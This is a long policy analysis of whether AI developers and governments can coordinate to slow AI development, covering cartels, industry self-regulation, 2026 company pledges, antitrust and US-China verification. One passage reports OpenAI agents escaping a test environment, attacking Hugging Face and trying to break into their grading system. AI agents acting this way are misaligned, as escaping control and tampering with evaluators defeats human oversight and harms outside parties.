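In the United States, states acted before Congress did. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law took nine months to enact, but the whole effort took about twenty months because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027.

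Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by the end of 2025, and it could not agree to block state AI laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can issue such an order without a vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as easily.

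Britain's government won a large majority in 2024, and few others could block its legislation. It had promised to regulate AI, but Chatham House finds that it has concentrated on attracting American investment instead. Deadlock cannot explain that choice. The government held back partly because it feared losing business to other countries, which is a coordination problem between states that parliamentary reform would not solve.

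## Can competing firms agree to hold back?

Companies, like governments, fear losing out to rivals. When companies agree to hold back, they most often do so by forming a cartel, whose members charge more or sell less than they would if they competed. Cartels usually harm the public, but their long history is evidence of whether competitors can keep promises that no court will enforce.

### How long cartels last

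In a 2006 review of research on cartels, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades, so the average is a poor predictor of how long any one cartel will last.

Cheating broke up some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found that two other problems were more serious: high prices attracted new firms, and members struggled to adjust their agreement when demand or costs changed. AI companies that agreed to slow down would probably face both problems. Other developers would have time to catch up while the leaders paused, and a limit that suits one generation of models may not suit the next.

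In 2011 the same economists studied 81 international cartels that authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted about eight years on average, and most ended because an antitrust authority stepped in. Cartels that compensated members who lost sales were less likely to fall apart, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may partly be a symptom of a failing cartel, which has more cheats to punish.

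Compensation can also serve as a mild punishment. Harrington (2013), in *Evaluating Mergers for Coordinated Effects*, notes that many cartels make a firm that cheats transfer sales to the other members instead of starting a price war. For example, a firm that sells 33 units on a quota of 30 might have to buy 3 from a member that fell short. The other members gain by imposing this punishment, so it meets Barrett's test of a credible threat.

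### Two industries that policed themselves

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's insurer requires plants to belong to the institute and charges the better plants lower premiums.

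The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a plant down. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown it sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the management, and the company's chairman and president left soon afterwards. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

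Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody knows how much of the drop the institute caused. The operators had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident anywhere could have closed every plant, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*. Most operators were also regional monopolies, so one that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less.

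The American chemical industry was similarly alarmed in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, under which members promised to follow common codes on pollution and safety. In its early years the scheme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel members who failed to meet the codes.

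Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the scheme in 2000, using government data on toxic emissions from thousands of factories. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. One explanation is that membership gave companies a better reputation whether or not they improved.

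The obvious difference between the two schemes is that a nuclear operator could lose money or its licence to run a plant. But chemical companies, unlike nuclear operators, also competed for customers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an outside enforcer. A disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules on all of them, as with nuclear power, but AI companies compete even more fiercely than chemical companies.

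### What AI companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies defining how much risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies later made the same promises. The policies were due in February 2025. By March, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted twelve published policies.

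Some companies followed their safety policies when it was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

Other firms were less careful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored sixteen companies on earlier promises to the White House, using only what the companies had made public. The companies averaged 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting models from theft. Companies may do more about security than they disclose, so the 17 per cent probably understates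 their efforts.

The most important changes concerned rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would announce any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer called a later Anthropic pledge to slow down "a pledge that never has to be kept", saying it applied only if every rival did the same.

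Conditional promises can be sincere, since A and B also rely on them in the repeated game. But A and B start by holding back, and each can see what the other is doing. If both start by racing and each waits for the other to stop, they will keep racing despite making the same promise.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026 some of the companies wanted the government to intervene. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that voluntary disclosure was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block dangerous models, as Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*.

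In July OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. They escaped from a closed test environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

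Amodei did call for a slowdown, in an essay on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democracies would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

He accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

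*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies backed Anthropic's Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the four, including Amodei, accepted a specific limit on his own company's speed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to take alone was admitting the evaluators.

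David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without the government if their unreleased models frightened them. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies could do so because they were far enough ahead of everyone else to set the pace themselves.

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes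 that it has no penalties and that companies need not publish what their auditors find. In these respects it resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute, although it does provide for outside auditors.

Amodei returned on 30 November with five rules that he wanted Congress to make law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises them:

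- Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards.

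The waiting period would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. The following models take 60 days, then 30, then 15, so the whole series takes less than 240 days however many models it contains. If the company must wait 90 days before using each model to develop the next, it can build only about four generations a year, compared with about 26 if the wait is 14 days.

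Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans the same day. Amodei still considered a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

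### What the companies have actually done

After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. These pauses were more a response to the breach than an example of a firm holding back in a race with its competitors.

Anthropic seems to have lost the most ground before any of the essays came out, by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. In November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved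 to safety work and that more than 100 others will follow.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November. The objection about verification is sound, although Anthropic had mentioned a delay in an October filing to investors, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. The releases are weaker evidence against the delay, because a delay in the first stage of training would affect releases only months later.

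OpenAI has followed Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the idea but says neither company gives evaluators an employee's full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The nuclear institute's inspectors had an easier job because one utility gained little from learning how another ran its reactor.

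Each company took these steps on its own. They show that a leading developer can accept a delay of weeks or months without an agreement, but not whether several developers would keep to an agreement.

### What competition law allows

An agreement between rivals to slow down might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each decided its own timetable.

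Good intentions may not protect competing firms that agree to hold back. An American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

US officials accept many forms of cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that companies can probably share technical information about vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents, and test models together. The antitrust risk grows when they discuss release dates, spending on training or the pace of development. An agreement that could stop a race is therefore riskier legally than cooperation that companies have little reason to abandon.

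Rivals can sometimes reach an understanding without meeting. Harrington describes how General Electric stopped negotiating the price of its turbine generators and published a price book. Westinghouse could have taken business by undercutting those prices, but it adopted the same policy and routinely matched them for twelve years. A company that publicly slows its research and invites others to follow could prompt a similar response. But rivals may need months to find out whether it has really slowed down, whereas they can check a price book in minutes.

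The companies also lack clear guidance. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. The Justice Department has resumed issuing business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Private plaintiffs can still sue a company that has such a letter, and can claim three times their losses. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

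AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A narrower option is a "safe harbour", a law protecting specified kinds of safety cooperation. One group has suggested protecting joint research by companies with less than 25 per cent of the market, but this limit would probably exclude the leading companies, whose cooperation matters most.

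Most antitrust specialists oppose an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining an exemption with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks legitimate safety work does not need an exemption. In a poll of experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

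A law that required every company to wait would avoid most of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition. The companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them down, although they might break the law by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

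### Who gains from a common rule?

Supporters of a common rule argue that it lets companies slow down when, like A and B, they want to but would lose by doing so alone. Two companies are enough for a race, which Sacks overlooks when he replies that the two leaders can slow down whenever they like. Amodei also argues that voluntary commitments can fail if a single company abandons them. A law binds the reluctant companies too, and the government can punish those that break it without harming those that comply.

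Critics answer that companies tend to ask for rules that suit them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Sacks's version concerns fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with $50 million in revenue cannot operate. In *Incumbent Advantage*, aicentral makes a similar point about the White House accord, whose signatories already had most of the safety teams and auditors it calls for. If Congress turned the accord into law, only their smaller competitors would have to add them.

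Legislators could exempt small developers, as California did by applying its law only to the largest. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. With a wider exemption, the law protects incumbents less but misses more risks.

The charge of capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory audits burden small companies most, and an antitrust exemption would mainly help large ones. But he also wants to keep states free to pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause even when they follow the rules, both of which could be expensive for Anthropic.

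The effect of the waiting period depends on how Congress defines a more capable model. If the wait applied only to models stronger than any already in use, it would slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. If it applied to any model much stronger than the same company's last one, it would also slow the companies catching up and help keep the leaders ahead.

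## Could the United States and China limit an AI race with today's institutions?

To slow down for longer than their lead over Chinese companies allows, American AI companies would need an agreement between the two governments. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how fast either country develops AI.

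### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American export controls. A second round never took place. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that President Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month and agreed to launch a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

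China's commerce ministry said the first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government "in November".

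It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and may have treated that meeting as a substitute. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it announces no rule.

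After returning to Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent was more specific, but gave two versions of what the presidents had agreed. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first describes a human role in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then only in launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so those statements can't settle which version is correct.

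### What would a binding limit need?

To limit AI development, the United States and China would have to agree on what to restrict, how to find each other's chips, how to check what the chips are doing, and how to respond to a breach. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 taxonomy, sorts eight of them. One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would create a coalition led by the two countries.

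The draft mainly restricts compute. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires countries to declare those above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the limit. This limit is relatively easy to check because inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity that training uses.

A cap on training compute would weaken over time because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer training at the cap two years from now could build a model that would take eight times as much compute today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects a cap to slow progress but not stop it.

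Negotiators could instead restrict models' capabilities, which are closer to what people fear. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and it is much easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it cannot.

Scher and colleagues also propose banning some research, including work that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a new training method can be stored in a short file or memorised. One catalogue lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research. Interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology. Without these measures, the Soviet Union largely hid its huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

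Governments could start tracking AI chips with existing tools. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave its factories. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

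The draft requires countries to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would need only a month, and they would fit in an ordinary warehouse that satellites couldn't distinguish from its neighbours. So a limit this low works only if inspectors can account for nearly every chip, and the median estimate of chips smuggled in a single year is 140,000.

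Declared data centres are easier to check than undeclared ones. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres and trains a forbidden model in five of them. Inspectors who visit ten at random each month have a 42 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five in the first month, and about an 80 per cent chance within three months. But they would also have to recognise the forbidden training, which is difficult because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

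In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat a small part of the training to see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. This requires chips that keep accurate logs even when their owner wants to falsify them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent verification methods, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but that some of the technology still had to be developed. A total shutdown would be simpler to verify than a limit, because it is much easier to check that a chip is switched off, but customers would lose the services that run on those chips.

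No existing body has the right to carry out such inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency took decades to build up its powers over nuclear material, and those powers do not cover data centres.

**Responding to a breach.** Countries could impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Finke describes a more ambitious idea from other researchers, in which each member holds a digital key to the others' AI chips and can stop the chips by withholding the key. That would need new hardware in every large data centre. The remaining option is for the other country to start racing again, which needs no institution but works only if that country discovers the breach in time.

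### How compute growth shortens a pause

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how much time a country has if its rival secretly breaks an agreement. Gan wanted to test a five-year pause by both countries. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and progresses through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, with copying accounting for 81 per cent of its initial progress. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

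But the countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts two years into the pause has far more compute than one that starts on the first day, so it takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

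Let T be the number of months a secret project needs to catch up, and let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would detect an ongoing violation. The chance that a cheater escapes detection for T months is then e^(−mT). As before, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mT) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.68, or mT ≥ 0.383.

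Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and each gains only 1.5 from the agreement, so m can be at most 0.056 and T must be at least 6.9 months. The table shows Gan's results at different points in the pause, assuming each country buys just enough monitoring to deter cheating.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
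| **0** | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, far short of five years, the agreement is worth less to each country than an open race, and both would let it lapse. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, neither country will sign. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. A two-month delay in restarting research has the same effect. The agreement can last 25.5 months if the two countries also carry out the same safety research and verify that they are doing so.

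These results suggest that an agreement should limit the number of chips as well as how countries use them. If neither side could add compute during the pause, a secret project would take as long to catch up in the second year as in the first.

The exact dates deserve little weight because they depend on illustrative payoffs and costs. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. In its main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes work when the 36-month pause ends and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If reaching that level first is what counts, the follower gains much less by cheating and the agreement could last longer.

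In the model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time would need six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would cost each country about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Greater danger can also weaken the agreement. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in an open race. In the scenario Gan uses for the pace of AI progress, the chance is 80 per cent, and a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart the race doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then works for about four months. But in Fudenberg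 and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier.

### How would the limit end?

Neither country is likely to give up better AI forever, so negotiators would also have to decide when the limit ends. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, ozone and the climate, and found none that specifies when members have achieved its purpose and can stop. Their exit terms mainly cover how a single member can leave.

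Finke considers several ways to end an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race again. Letting a panel of experts decide when AI is safe enough would fit the agreement's purpose better, but governments may weigh the risks differently and dislike handing over the decision. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

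A member would have to give four months' notice before withdrawing. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly obtain enough chips to match the leaders, so members must be free to respond before it can use them. Most treaties require longer notice, and four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had analysed.

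Four months' notice also seems to be enough warning for the members who stay. In Gan's model, the follower still needs 5.7 months to catch up after two years of pause, so a leader that restarted promptly would remain ahead. The notice period doesn't protect against a country that trains a model in secret before announcing its withdrawal.

### Who keeps the lead?

A joint pause would freeze the American lead, so China would have to accept second place during the pause and the United States would have to give up the chance to get further ahead. Gan's model shows how sensitive an agreement is to an unequal outcome. The model assumes that the two countries would end up with equal influence over the future, whether they raced or reached an agreement. If the leader gets 55 per cent instead, the agreement is worth less to the follower but successful cheating is worth as much as before, and the pause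 can last only 10.8 months. At 60 per cent, it can last less than three months.

Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. One reply is that a lead also gives a country time to be careful. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length (27 per cent), although it uses up the whole lead. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the most advanced level. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches that level, the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent even with a two-year joint pause.

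The lead may also be short. Finke puts it at about seven months. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer. But anyone can download an open-weight model and build on it, and a ban on new training runs would not withdraw models already released.

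A follower that keeps up through its own research is harder to deter than one that copies. In Gan's model, if China had as much compute as the United States but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start unless monitoring became cheaper.

AI is also progressing faster. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Gan finds that the speed of AI progress, as opposed to the growth of compute, hardly changes how long a pause can last. The bigger problem is the time it takes to negotiate one. The two governments took 28 months to get from the Geneva talks to an agreement on a regular dialogue. If progress is now twice as fast, AI would change as much during another 28 months of talks as it would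 have in almost five years at the earlier pace, and the negotiators could agree on limits written for obsolete models.

### Chips and military sites

Export controls make both governments more suspicious. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

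The controls could help an agreement by lengthening the time China would need to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, and halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's methods adds 2.9 months. But controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which American officials cannot count through sales records. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because China is building its own supply. China also has good reason to fear that the United States would use an inventory of Chinese chips to design the next controls.

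The United States could offer China better chips in return for inspections, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the news agency AFP that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might create a better atmosphere. That may be right for the first few meetings, but the United States could not then use the talks to offer what China most obviously wants from it.

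Any limit would have to cover military data centres, since a government that wanted to cheat would use them first. Nuclear powers have let rivals into military sites before, as when New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. But inspectors can count missiles without learning much about how well they work, while an inspector who can see what a military data centre is computing may learn secrets worth more than the agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model counts only the money spent on monitoring, so it leaves out this security risk.

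Engineers can sometimes reduce the problem with an instrument that reveals only one fact, such as the neutron detectors that distinguished one Soviet missile from another. An equivalent for chips would show only whether a training run had passed the limit. Both countries would have to trust that it contained no hidden way to spy or cheat, so they would probably need to build it together.

### What could the two governments do now?

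The channel for AI incidents is achievable, because both sides lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took only eight months to agree on their hotline. The American and Chinese governments have not said publicly who will staff the new channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning. They can settle all of this without inspections. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria a government could still misread a technical failure. Both governments must also be willing to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

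The governments could also share methods for testing models. Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they might begin with non-sensitive technical information. The promise to keep humans in charge of major military operations also requires little sacrifice, since few leaders would want to hand such decisions to a machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

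These are shallow agreements, in Downs and colleagues' terms. They could prevent an accidental war, which would be very valuable, but they don't require either country to give up any advantage in the race. Even if both countries kept all of them for ten years, outsiders would still not know whether the two could keep to a limit on AI training.

Some intermediate steps would be more informative. The two countries could exchange counts of their largest chip clusters, let each other's engineers visit one civilian data centre, or test monitoring equipment on a small set of chips. These steps would not slow anyone down, and they would show how much monitoring costs, which is one of the two inputs that change Gan's dates the most. The September and November announcements include no such steps.

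Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but that countries lacked the political will to do so. A year later, Trump wants joint guardrails with China. But VOA reports that in Shenzhen he also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems hard to reconcile with letting foreign inspectors count American chips.

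## How do long-run forecasts change with what they assume about coordination?

Someone predicting next year's AI policy can take today's treaties and governments more or less as given. Those may change over centuries, so a long-run forecaster has to assume something about whether states and firms will ever learn to stop racing each other. Many forecasters never state this assumption, although changing it can turn a hopeful forecast into a bleak one.

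### A future that nobody chose

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The term doesn't cover a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied, or competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. It also excludes extinction, although a failure to coordinate could cause that as well.

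Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they took over the land because farmed land could feed more people. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Assadi disagrees with the writer Jared Diamond, who called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", because he thinks nobody made the decision. A band could refuse to farm, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming, and Stone Age people had no way to agree on a rule for everyone.

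Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence, and other accounts of how farming spread may give more weight to choice. The example also shows that an unchosen change can eventually turn out well, since most people today are richer and live longer than nearly everyone before them. But nobody planned that improvement, and it took about ten thousand years.

Competition could shape the future permanently in two ways. If technology stops advancing, whatever practices are most competitive then may stay dominant forever. Competition may also change what people want, so that their descendants, who might gain full control over the future, would use it to pursue aims their ancestors would have rejected.

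### Space colonists and digital minds

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson described an extreme case in which nobody coordinates the settlement of space. Colonists who use everything they have to found more colonies will gradually outnumber those who also want something else. Suppose one kind of colony doubles in number every generation, while another spends a little on art and grows only 1.9-fold. If both start equally common, colonies without art will outnumber those with it by about 170 to 1 after 100 generations, even if no colony attacks another.

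Colonists could solve the problem by agreeing to leave some resources for art, but the agreement would be very hard to enforce. News from a colony 50 light years away takes 50 years to arrive, so a colony that broke the agreement would have at least that long before anyone could respond.

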